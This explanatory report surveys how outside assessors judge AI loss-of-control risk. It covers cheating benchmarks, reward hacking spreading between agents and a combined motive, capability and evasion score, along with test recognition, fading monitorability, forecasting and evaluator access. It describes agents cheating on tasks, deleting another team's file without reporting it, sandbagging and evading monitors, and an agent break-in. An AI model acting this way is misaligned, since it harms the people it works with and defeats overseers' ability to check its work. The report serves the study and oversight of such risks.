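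*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a benchmark with 25 scenarios in 11 environments. Gray Swan repeats each variant five times, and the score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the scenarios. In one scenario, an agent has to free up space in a storage area that several teams share. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

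Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 20 models on this benchmark. These are some of the results:

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. The difference between cheating rates of 0.8% and 1.1% means little in a test of this size, but the nearly eightyfold difference between the lowest and highest rates in the table is too large to be due to chance.

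Results therefore vary too much between models to treat the industry as uniform. The average of 0.8% and 62.8%, for example, is about 32%, which is far from either model's result. Models from the same company can also differ widely. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated nearly eight times as often as its Gemini 4 Neon, so an assessor who tested one model per company could get a very different picture of Google depending on the choice.

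The table also doesn't rank companies by risk, which depends on the number of runs as well as the rate of cheating. A company that starts ten million runs at a 1% rate will have 100,000 runs with cheating, while one that starts 10,000 runs at 60% will have 6,000. Risk also depends on what the agents can access and how skilled they are, since clumsy cheating is easier to catch. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports the view that a model's conduct on small tasks is a warning about its conduct on important ones. That's plausible when the rate of cheating is high. An agent that deletes a colleague's file to finish a chore probably shouldn't have access to anything valuable. A low rate is less informative, because a model that behaves well when little is at stake might behave differently when it has more to gain.

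Low scores also depend on how well testers detect cheating. UK AISI has measured cheating in its own tests using an AI monitor that reads each agent's reasoning and actions. It treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases.

OpenAI is at the top of the table even though its agents recently broke into Hugging Face. The tested models are newer, and OpenAI may well have improved their training. The conditions also differ, since in July many of the agents faced very hard tasks, and they could see what others were doing.

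In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested how much an AI agent's cheating depends on seeing another agent cheat. The 17 experiments used six frontier models and 20,111 agents, which could see a shared record of their teammates' work. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate cheat. When the record showed that a cheat had been accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated too. Most agents copied the cheat even when it was labelled as rejected. On a new problem with an empty record, cheating was still more common among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat (70%) than among those that had earlier seen an empty record (32%).

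This means that a cheating rate of 0.8% among agents working alone can understate the risk when agents work together. Among 1,000 agents working alone, about eight would cheat. If the 1,000 shared a workspace, there would almost certainly be at least one cheater for the others to copy. In Vaid's networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Companies therefore need to test agents in teams if they run them that way.

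### One score for loss of control

Tests of ability and tests of behaviour each cover only part of what loss of control requires. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tries to combine the results of both into one number for each model. It splits the risk into three factors, much like METR's means, motive and opportunity, and those factors into 13 aspects.

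| Factor | Aspects |
|---|---|
| Misaligned motive | Curiosity beyond the task, self-preservation, power-seeking, favouring AI over human interests, sycophancy |
| Harm-enabling capability | Autonomy, hacking, knowledge relevant to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons |
| Monitoring evasion | Situational awareness, sandbagging, deception, persuasion, sabotage of controls |

Huang and colleagues measured the aspects with 29 tasks, mostly from existing benchmarks, and combined the results into a score for each factor. They then multiplied the three:

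score = motive × capability × evasion

A model that scored 0.4 for misaligned motive, 0.6 for capability and 0.4 for evasion would have an overall score of 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.096. If better training halved the motive score, the overall score would also halve, to 0.048. The scores are multiplied instead of averaged so that a model with no misaligned motive scores zero, however capable it is. A second model with scores of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.8 would also get 0.096, but it would need different remedies because its motives are less misaligned and it is much better at getting past monitors.

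The score isn't a probability, so 0.096 doesn't mean a 10% chance of losing control. Multiplying the factors can also understate the danger when they occur together. For example, a model might have a harmful aim in 10% of situations and evade monitors in exactly those situations. Its averages for motive and evasion would both be 0.1 and their product 0.01, even though both factors are present in 10% of situations. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't modelled such interactions.

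Thirteen models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and several Chinese models, scored between 0.06 and 0.17. Capability alone didn't determine the order. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro were similarly capable, but Gemini 3 Pro was better at evading monitors and failed more often. Turning on written reasoning made results worse for Alibaba's Qwen models, raising their motive scores by 18–33%.

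Huang and colleagues describe this range as below a "substantial level" that may enable loss of control. Nobody knows where that level is, because no model with a known score has caused a loss of control.

### Does the score predict anything?

To check the score, Huang and colleagues built 20 simulated scenarios in four groups. The groups covered agents altering their own training, undermining competing agents, pursuing hidden goals, and working with other AI systems to get around restrictions. Each scenario had 20 versions with different surface details, making 400 test cases. A case counted as a failure only if the agent achieved the harmful goal and an older model, GPT-4.1, found nothing wrong in the record afterwards.

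Models with higher overall scores had higher average failure rates, with a correlation of 0.84 (1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship). Huang and colleagues also scored each model for each scenario, using the aspects most relevant to that scenario. Across all combinations of model and scenario, the correlation between these scores and failure rates was weaker, at 0.57.

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation that a straight line accounts for, about 71% for 0.84 and 32% for 0.57. So the score is quite good at ranking these models and considerably worse at predicting which model will fail in which scenario. Even the ranking is uncertain, because with only 13 models a standard calculation gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.54 to 0.95 for the higher correlation. That calculation assumes the models are independent, but five of them are Qwen models, which probably share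 some strengths and faults.

A bigger difficulty is that the outcomes are simulated too. The study shows that a set of short tests can forecast the results of longer tests, which is useful because short tests are cheaper to run. It doesn't show how the results of either relate to actual loss of control.

Scores on the short and long tests may also correlate because a model that readily follows harmful instructions or plays along with a story could do badly on both, even if it had no harmful aims of its own. In one scenario, the agent's instructions are to copy a dangerous piece of code to a hidden folder before deleting the original. Another gives the agent a grand role as the head architect of future AI models. Such compliance would still matter for misuse, but it would reveal little about an agent that goes wrong without being told to.

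Some of the evidence goes beyond correlation. Huang and colleagues retrained one model, Qwen3.5-27B, on the motives for which it had scored badly, and its failure rate fell from 32% to 25%. Telling the monitor which kinds of evasion to expect brought the rate down to 22%. This suggests that the score identifies weaknesses worth fixing, at least in the simulations. The evidence would be much more persuasive if the score predicted which models misbehaved most in companies' real work. For now, the score is better suited to choosing which models to examine more closely than to deciding whether a company's risk is low.

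### When models recognise a test

All these behavioural results could be too favourable if models know when someone is testing them. Huang and colleagues found that the models were good at recognising their circumstances, averaging 0.71 for situational awareness. The models were much less inclined to act on that knowledge, averaging 0.18 for sandbagging and 0.21 for sabotage. The researchers conclude that a model that recognises a monitor won't necessarily evade it.

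Some models, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, were highly aware of their situation but rarely acted against controls in tests. Huang and colleagues suggest that alignment training may explain results like this. The low scores are encouraging, but a model that behaved well because it had recognised the test would get the same scores.

Recognising tests could make the best models look several times better than they are, but it's unlikely to account for the whole spread in Gray Swan's table, which runs from 0.8% to 62.8%. Suppose a model never cheats when it recognises a test and cheats at its normal rate otherwise. If it recognises 70% of tests, its measured rate will be 30% of its normal rate. A measured rate of 0.8% would then correspond to a real one of about 2.7%, still far below 62.8%. To hide a real rate of 62.8% behind a measured 0.8%, the model would have to recognise nearly 99% of the tests.

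The argument gets weaker as models improve, because each further gain in recognising tests hides more misbehaviour. If a model recognised 90% of tests and behaved well in all of those, its real rate of misbehaviour would be ten times the measured rate, and at 99% it would be 100 times. A model might also be best at recognising the tests that matter most, since evaluators can make a routine coding job look real more easily than a chance to seize a company's computers.

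When a model recognizes a test, its results can also look worse than they should. A model that takes a scenario for fiction may do something it wouldn't do if it thought real people were involved. This isn't entirely reassuring, because models can also mistake a real situation for fiction, as they may have done in AISI's test in July.

Assessors could learn more by comparing test results with how often the same models cheat in a company's everyday work, where there is no test to recognise. If they cheat much more often there on tasks of similar difficulty, the tests understate how often the models cheat. Only the companies have the records needed for this comparison.

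## How long does a judgement stay valid?

Any judgement about the coming months needs extrapolation, which METR (2025) listed as one of four kinds of evidence in its original plan. Assessors take a measured trend, estimate when it will reach a level that matters, and treat the present judgement as valid until some time before then. In its spring exercise, METR warned only of "the coming months" and did not say when readers should stop relying on the result.

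### From a trend to an expiry date

Many measures of AI capability have grown roughly exponentially, which means that they double in a fixed time. If a quantity is x₀ today and doubles every d months, then after t months it will be

x(t) = x₀ × 2^(t/d)

and it will reach a level L after

T = d × log₂(L/x₀)

months. Suppose agents can now complete tasks that take a person 40 hours, and an assessor thinks they would have to manage 320-hour tasks before they could keep a rogue deployment hidden. (The 320 is invented.) That is an eightfold increase, or three doublings. At the recent doubling time of about 3.6 months for METR's time horizon, agents would get there in just under 11 months.

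The threshold and the doubling time are both uncertain. If the threshold is wrong by a factor of two, the date moves by one doubling time, here 3.6 months. An error in the doubling time changes the whole wait in proportion. With a doubling time of seven months, the average from 2019, three doublings would take 21 months.

The AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit best known for a scenario called *AI 2027*, has publicly changed both inputs. It forecasts when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for programming. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* why their estimates moved more than a year earlier between January and April. Kokotajlo had thought the milestone required agents that could reliably do three years' worth of human work, but lowered that to one year's worth. This removed about 1.6 doublings, or roughly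 six months at his new doubling time of four months. Shortening the doubling time from 5.5 months to four cut the remaining wait by more than a quarter on its own.

By August the same forecasters had lost some faith in the method. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) call it a huge weakness that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to the milestone, or whether any finite one does. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers. A speed-up of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so they track the speed-up minus 1 and assume that it doubles at regular intervals. With each doubling, a programmer who works 1.5 times as fast with AI would go on to work 2, 3 and then 5 times as fast. But someone still has to decide which speed-up is enough to reach the milestone, and this problem is worse for loss of control because no one has ever seen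 the level at which it happens.

A judgement's expiry date should also come from the early end of the estimate of when a dangerous capability will arrive. If the median date is 11 months away, a judgement labelled as valid for 11 months has an even chance of becoming outdated before then. If there is a one-in-ten chance that the capability arrives within five months, five months is a more sensible period.

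### Ninety-seven days

Part of a judgement's period of validity has usually passed by the time anyone reads it. Anthropic's August report covered models up to 15 July 2026 and came out 30 days later. The review by Jurkovic and colleagues came out on 20 October, 97 days after 15 July. A quantity that doubles every three months would roughly double over those 97 days.

Three months is only an illustration, but at least one measure has grown that fast. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models choose and interpret experiments. The model decides what to try on one of eight AI research problems, and a second AI agent, the same one in every run, writes the code and reports the results. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, with up to 40 hours of computing time on a single chip. If the best expert on a problem needed all 40 hours to reach a score and the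 model reached it in 20, the model gets a 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). Since December 2025 this measure has doubled about every 3.0 months (interval 1.7 to 5.0), compared with every 14 months before then.

Jaffe and Sherburn also compared the models' final scores, ignoring how much computing time they had used. Those doubled every 14.6 months throughout, with no acceleration at all. In other words, models have become much quicker at finding a good answer without getting better answers at the same pace. The delay therefore matters more or less depending on what an assessor measures:

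| Measure | Doubling time | Growth in 97 days |
|---|---|---|
| TasteVal, computing time needed | 3.0 months | 2.1 times |
| METR's time horizon, recent trend | 3.6 months | 1.8 times |
| METR's time horizon, average from 2019 | 7 months | 1.4 times |
| TasteVal, final scores | 14.6 months | 1.2 times |

The judgement could still be right even if the capability doubled during the delay. Counted in doublings, the delay would have used up a third of the margin by the day the review appeared if the capability had to grow eightfold to become dangerous, and all of it if the capability had to grow only twofold. The delay matters especially for this review because it rested mainly on the models' limited capabilities.

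METR's four-company exercise was quicker. Its report came out on 19 May, about seven weeks after its coverage ended in March. So faster reviews are possible, though a rushed one may miss things. An easier improvement would be for the company to state, on the day a review appears, whether it has started using a more capable model since the coverage date.

### When AI speeds up AI research

The formula assumes that the doubling time stays the same, but it probably won't if AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their successors. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR investigated whether this was happening at Anthropic. Between 12 August and 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff held around 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount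 and AI use.

They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. Their main measurement was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. Since October 2025, that score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

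The result depends quite heavily on the method of analysis. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR offers two explanations for the 1.4 figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

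The cause is harder to establish than the speed. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. Its informed guess was that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October, though other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. This share cannot be measured directly, because nobody can observe the same company over the same months without AI. METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

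Anthropic set its early warning threshold at a research speedup of a factor of two. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from numbers in that version. METR's own later estimate had an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, so no available measurement could distinguish 1.97 from 2.03. A company that waits for clear proof that it has crossed such a threshold will probably notice months late, so it would do better to act when the estimate comes close.

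Individual productivity is a different quantity, though people often confuse the two. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. METR researcher Kwa (2026) calculated from this that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output, if the new code was as good as the old. Others at METR disagree. In a survey by METR (2026), participants reported a median gain in the value of their work of between 1.4 and 2 times, and METR gave tentative reasons to doubt even that. Redwood Research, in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, considers it very unlikely that AI is as useful to Anthropic as having its staff do everything four times as fast.

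Speeding up staff speeds up progress by a smaller factor, because staff still have to wait for experiments. Suppose half the time needed for an advance is human work and half is computation. If AI makes the human half four times as fast, the advance takes 0.125 + 0.5 = 0.625 of the original time, which is a speed-up of 1.6. Even infinitely fast staff would only double the pace. A doubling of the overall pace of progress would therefore imply a very large gain in staff productivity, or better use of the computation. TasteVal measures how well computation is used, which is one reason its fast trend deserves attention.

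Feedback of this kind makes a trend fitted to past data underestimate later growth. Suppose a capability has doubled every four months, and each doubling now takes 20% less time than the last because better models speed up the research. The next doublings take 4, 3.2, 2.6 and 2.0 months, and so on. After four months, both trends give a doubling. After a year, the old trend gives an eightfold increase and the new one sixteenfold. After 16 months, they give 16-fold and 128-fold increases.

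The example can't continue for long, because it would produce infinitely many doublings by month 20. Something would slow it down first, such as a shortage of chips. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. The two curves hardly differ in the first few months, so feedback barely affects an assessor's forecast for the next quarter, but it makes a forecast for the next two years nearly useless.

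Averaging across a period in which progress sped up also understates the current rate. If the old rate held for 19 months and a rate 1.9 times as high held for the following 12, the average over the whole period is about 1.35 times the old rate. An assessor who extrapolated that average would expect nearly 30% less progress than the current rate implies, before allowing for any further acceleration. Using only recent data avoids this but leaves fewer points to fit.

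### Premises expire too

METR's spring judgement depended on trends and on the premise that the most capable models had to write out their reasoning on hard tasks. We can't use a growth curve to estimate how long a premise like this will hold, because it can fail as soon as a company switches to a different model.

By December, models were becoming harder to monitor. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make models monitorable had declined in pre-release tests. Models increasingly solved hard problems without visible reasoning. AISI measured this with mathematics problems, rating each by how long a strong competition student would need. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes, without writing down any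 working. No model that AISI had tested earlier got beyond about six minutes.

That is nearly a sevenfold increase. At a doubling time of three months, an increase that large would take more than eight months, but here it came with a single model. In its August report, Anthropic had listed as one limitation that relevant capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale.

METR's premise still holds. It was about long chains of step-by-step reasoning, and a model that already knows the right technique may need few steps to solve a problem that takes a student 40 minutes. Keeping a large deployment hidden for weeks still seems to require a lot of written planning. But an agent might well decide on one harmful command, and how to disguise it, with no more thought than such a problem takes. Monitors that read reasoning may therefore still protect against elaborate schemes but miss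 some brief ones.

AISI expected the decline, but not so quickly. In May it set out how the foundations of oversight were likely to erode. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that some of the properties it tracks have since weakened "faster than we anticipated".

Other premises could fail at around the same time. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) told a US Senate subcommittee that models increasingly understand when someone is evaluating them, and are becoming skilled enough at hacking that they might hide evidence of misbehaviour. Awareness of evaluation would undermine test results, and hidden evidence would undermine logs. An assessor who relied on tests, logs and visible reasoning could lose confidence in all three within one generation of models.

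A judgement therefore needs both a date and a list of events that would end it early. For example, it might end early if a model solves problems above a stated difficulty without writing out its reasoning, or if a new architecture lets a model reason at length internally. With such a list, readers of METR's spring report would have known how to interpret AISI's December result, whose timing nobody could have predicted.

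### How well have forecasters done?

Setting an expiry date for a judgement means forecasting AI progress, so the record of such forecasts is relevant. Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, but readers who took their "in six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done fairly well.

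Some of the misses were large:

- Todd, more bullish than most, predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.
- Most forecasters expected the longest tasks that models complete 80% of the time to reach three hours by the end of 2026. Models got there in April.
- In December 2024 over 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

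Not every forecast erred in that direction. Events have moved only 70–90% as fast as in the *AI 2027* scenario. Todd's own forecast for AI companies' revenue may prove too high. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on economic output or employment by now.

The AI Futures Project's latest revision shows how quickly a careful forecast can become outdated. On 30 September, Kokotajlo told the Senate that he personally saw about a 50% chance of AI automating the whole research process by the end of 2028. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that they all now expected AI capable of replacing the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

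METR's finding at Anthropic influenced the update most. Lifland and colleagues inferred from the phrases "about twice as fast" and "perhaps 80% due to AI" that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. Less than three months earlier, their most aggressive forecast had given that less than a 4% chance of happening by November. Either something unlikely had happened or their model was wrong. They spent part of the update looking for a fault in the model but reached no firm conclusion.

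They then estimated the new date in several ways. Extrapolating from staff reports of how much AI helps them gave mid-2028. Extrapolating from the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated gave late 2027. The runs of their main model that matched the 1.7 figure gave a median of February 2027. These methods come from one group and share much of their evidence, yet the dates they give are more than a year apart. Several also depend on METR's estimate, so an error in it would shift those dates together.

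### The case for caution about short timelines

Forecasters have also overestimated progress. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) reports having seen fairly compelling arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant a time horizon of eight hours by August. GPT-5's time horizon was a little over two hours. At that year's doubling time of about 135 days, the shortfall is about eight months of progress. Greenblatt concluded that progress had been somewhat faster than the historical rate, but without any very large jumps.

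Forecasts over shorter periods have been better. Epoch AI checked a survey that forecast benchmark scores for the end of 2025. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. For simple computer tasks, the forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%. The one bad miss was on a hacking benchmark, where forecasters expected 62% and models reached 82%. The forecasts that clearly missed were again too low, but most were close enough to be useful for planning a few months ahead.

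Todd attributes a good part of the misses of the past 18 months to uncertainty in early 2025 about whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so one should not count them as many separate errors. Forecasters who assumed a pace between the old and new trends were too slow on nearly everything. Todd's forecasts became more accurate after correcting for this in late 2025, so anyone who now shortens every estimate to make up for past misses may be correcting twice.

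The fast trend might also end. *METR Time Horizons*, a 2026 analysis, argues that growth will probably slow in 2026 or 2027. Developers had been rapidly increasing reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. This training can grow very quickly while it uses a small share of a company's computing power, but once that share is large, further growth depends on buying more chips. The argument is sound as far as it goes. However, the analysis put growth at ten times a year, a doubling every 3.6 months, and METR's time horizon was still growing at about that rate in November, so any slowdown had not yet appeared there.

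The strongest reason for doubt is that the fast trends mostly concern tasks with clear answers. METR's estimate for Anthropic covers well-specified tasks, and Jaffe and Sherburn designed their tasks to be easy to verify with quick feedback. Neither measures the strategic judgement and stealth that an agent would need to keep a rogue deployment hidden. Those abilities may be improving much more slowly, but nobody has measured them well enough over time to know.

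For a near-term assessment, though, underestimating the growth rate does more harm than overestimating it. With an eightfold margin, a judgement would hold for 21 months if growth returned to a seven-month doubling time, but for only nine if the doubling time were three months. An assessor who wrongly planned for the faster rate would repeat the work after nine months, find little change, and have wasted some staff time and perhaps a little credibility. If the assessor wrongly planned for the slower rate, a government would rely on an outdated judgement for a year.

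## What information do companies supply, and what do they withhold?

Anyone can extend a trend from published benchmark scores, but an assessor has to ask the company which models it runs internally, what its agents can access, and whether anybody reads the alerts. The company also has a say in how much of the answer becomes public.

### What an assessor needs

An assessor needs five main kinds of information, and each supports a different conclusion.

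| What the company supplies | What it helps to establish | The problem without it |
|---|---|---|
| Unreleased models | What the company's best agents can do now | The assessor tests an older model and guesses about the current one |
| Raw reasoning, not a cleaned-up summary | Whether an agent overstepped knowingly, and whether a monitor could have noticed | Cheating and honest mistakes look alike |
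| Records of internal use, including permissions and numbers of runs | What agents have the opportunity to do, and how often they misbehave | The assessor can count incidents but can't calculate a rate |
| Monitoring results, including coverage and known misses | Whether the company would catch a rogue agent | A lack of alerts might only mean that nobody was monitoring |
| Training methods | Whether training rewarded cheating, or rewarded reasoning that looks good to readers | The assessor doesn't know how far to trust the reasoning |

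Tests of a finished model cover little of this. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development.

The alternative is an embedded assessment, in which outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. Inspectors already work on site in nuclear power, banking and meat production. In March 2026, METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitors and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the first embedded assessment at a frontier developer.

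Working on site doesn't guarantee full access. According to Charnock and colleagues, when METR and Redwood Research investigated the July break-in at OpenAI, they couldn't query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They could read what the agents had written but couldn't rerun them with one condition changed, which would have been the most direct way to test what caused the behaviour.

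Charnock and colleagues recommend giving evaluators the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments, and requiring the company to explain any refusal. Explaining refusals places very little burden on a company, and if the evaluator can publish them, readers know which conclusions were reached without the requested access.

### Two engagements at Anthropic

METR published two sets of findings about Anthropic in the autumn of 2026, under quite different terms.

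| | October review | November assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Misalignment risk | How much AI speeds up Anthropic's research |
| What METR saw | The internal version of Anthropic's August report | A private version of the report, other internal data and about 15 interviews |
| Anthropic's rights | To veto publication or redact any part | To redact non-public information |
| What Anthropic removed | Nothing | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |
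| What METR told readers | That there were no redactions | That there were redactions, and which conclusions depended on them |

The October review followed older terms because Jurkovic and colleagues had started work before Anthropic announced a new arrangement on 15 October. Under that arrangement, six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto what they publish. Anthropic can still require them to redact some sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

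Anthropic had more power over the October review, but far more information was withheld from readers in November. The difference in access probably explains most of this. An evaluator who reads one report written partly for outsiders sees little confidential information, whereas one who spends eleven weeks with internal data sees a lot, and it may be the best evidence. Better access therefore tends to make an assessor's conclusions more reliable but harder for others to check.

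An unused veto can still affect what people read. For example, reviewers may soften their criticism in advance to make sure it gets published. Readers can't tell directly whether this happened in October. Jurkovic and colleagues say that Anthropic's feedback led only to minor changes in wording and method and did not alter their conclusions, but their statement covers only changes they made after writing the review.

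Company vetoes also skew which reviews the public sees. Suppose evaluators write 100 reviews, 20 of them unfavourable, and companies veto half of the unfavourable ones. The public will see 80 favourable reviews and 10 unfavourable ones, so about 11% will be unfavourable instead of 20%. The overall impression would be too favourable even if every published review were completely honest. A rule that evaluators may always disclose that a review took place would mostly solve this problem, since people could then count the missing reviews.

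A company can also withhold evidence by leaving it out of a report rather than redacting it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that Anthropic's February report contained no specific redactions for METR to comment on. But the report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests of research ability and monitoring for signs of acceleration, and only summarized the results. METR had seen some of this evidence through other work with Anthropic, but did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave the evidence out.

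### What hidden evidence can tell a reader

A reader of the November assessment has to trust that METR reported honestly what it saw and that it interpreted the evidence correctly. The second is harder to trust, because METR said that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

Some invented numbers show how much a hidden argument should count. Suppose the public evidence leaves a reader 50% sure that AI is the main cause of faster progress at a company, and an evaluator who has seen everything is 80% sure. A reader who fully trusts the evaluator's judgement should also move to 80%. A reader who thinks there is a one-in-four chance that the evaluator's reading of the hidden evidence is worthless should end up at

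0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 50% = 72.5%.

The reader should therefore change their view quite a lot without seeing the evidence, but they can't find out whether the evaluator made a mistake. If ten scientists read the same conclusion and all move to 72.5%, their agreement doesn't amount to ten independent checks of that conclusion.

It matters whom the conclusion favours. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, and one of them was awkward for Anthropic: that its July models had plausibly already crossed an early warning threshold. A company has little reason to help an evaluator exaggerate a finding like that, so it deserves more trust than an equally opaque finding that everything is fine. (There is a complication here, since a company that wants to impress investors may not mind people thinking its research is speeding up.)

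The reason for the redactions also matters, because removing whatever looks bad makes the remaining evidence misleading, while removing only commercially valuable information leaves it incomplete but not necessarily slanted. Anthropic described the November redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Readers can't verify this, but METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

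Anthropic's August report shows how much an accurate summary can leave out. The public version put the speed-up of research below a factor of two but omitted that the private central estimate was only just below two. According to Brinsa, Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. A reader of the public version would probably have imagined a speed-up of perhaps 1.3 or 1.5, so "roughly two" would have been more informative.

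### The case for publishing evidence first

METR set out its own approach to risk assessment on 14 October. Under its transparency rules, which both November documents followed, a company may redact non-public information. In return, METR may disclose whether the company did so and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted information.

In September, after the summer's incidents, many people were discussing how outsiders could verify AI companies' safety claims or audit their compliance. Cotra, who works at METR but writes in a personal capacity, thinks this is premature and wants evaluators to be more ambitious. Companies' claims are too general to verify or disprove cleanly, and no company's public claims cover all the important questions about loss of control. There is also no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system would try to undermine human control, so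 auditors have no solid standard to check companies against.

On this view, the field first needs much more concrete evidence, both from companies and from outside investigators who work like scientists. These investigators would form hypotheses about the risk, find ways to test them, and publish as much of the evidence as they can. Readers would still have to trust the investigators not to lie, but they could judge for themselves what the evidence means.

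Cotra expects three benefits:

- Companies could learn from one another. Sharing details privately with a competitor is difficult, both socially and legally, so researchers mostly learn what rivals do from public documents. These are rarely detailed enough for another company to copy a safety measure and find out if it works.
- Scientists outside the companies could take part in setting standards. They would suffer from a catastrophe like everyone else but gain much less than company employees from moving faster, so they would probably strike a different balance between safety and speed.
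- People could judge the evaluators. If an evaluator publishes only a verdict, nobody can distinguish a careful investigation from a friendly one.

The last point seems the strongest, partly because it applies to METR as much as to anyone. Cotra concedes that METR's report on the July break-in described its methods but did not include the prompts or code used to analyse the transcripts. Six weeks after the essay appeared, METR published an assessment from which Anthropic had removed most of the best evidence. Readers can accept a few conclusions like that because of METR's reputation, but a less careful evaluator could use the same format, and readers would have trouble noticing the lack of care.

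### Trade secrets, competitors and safety cases

Companies say they have good reasons for secrecy. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety-relevant information could help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. Anthropic's answer is to let evaluators see the information and publish their reasoned conclusions.

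An evaluator on site may also see secrets unrelated to the assessment. Charnock and colleagues suggest ordinary precautions: supervising evaluators, keeping them away from unrelated work, limiting what they can take out of the building, and making them wait before they join a competitor. These precautions make on-site access safer, but the evidence remains just as hard to publish.

The worry about faster competitors is a stronger reason to withhold information than ordinary commercial secrecy. If Anthropic has found ways for AI to speed up research, publishing them could help other developers speed up too, which would be bad for safety as well as for Anthropic's profits. This argument applies well to the November assessment, which was about AI speeding up research.

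The concern about helping competitors applies much less to most evidence about control. A competitor can't build a better model by knowing what share of agent activity a company monitors, how long staff take to respond to an alert, or how many times an agent got past the monitors last month. One benefit Cotra hopes for is that companies will copy their rivals' safety measures. Publishing detailed weaknesses in monitors is a real problem because an agent with internet access could read about them, but a company could fix each weakness before publishing it.

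Delaying publication could also solve part of the problem with research secrets. In September more than 100 people, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They want redactions to be temporary and to protect only intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety. A research trick that is valuable today may be common knowledge in a year. If the evidence became public then, scientists could check whether the evaluator had interpreted it well, which would help them decide how far to trust the evaluator's next report.

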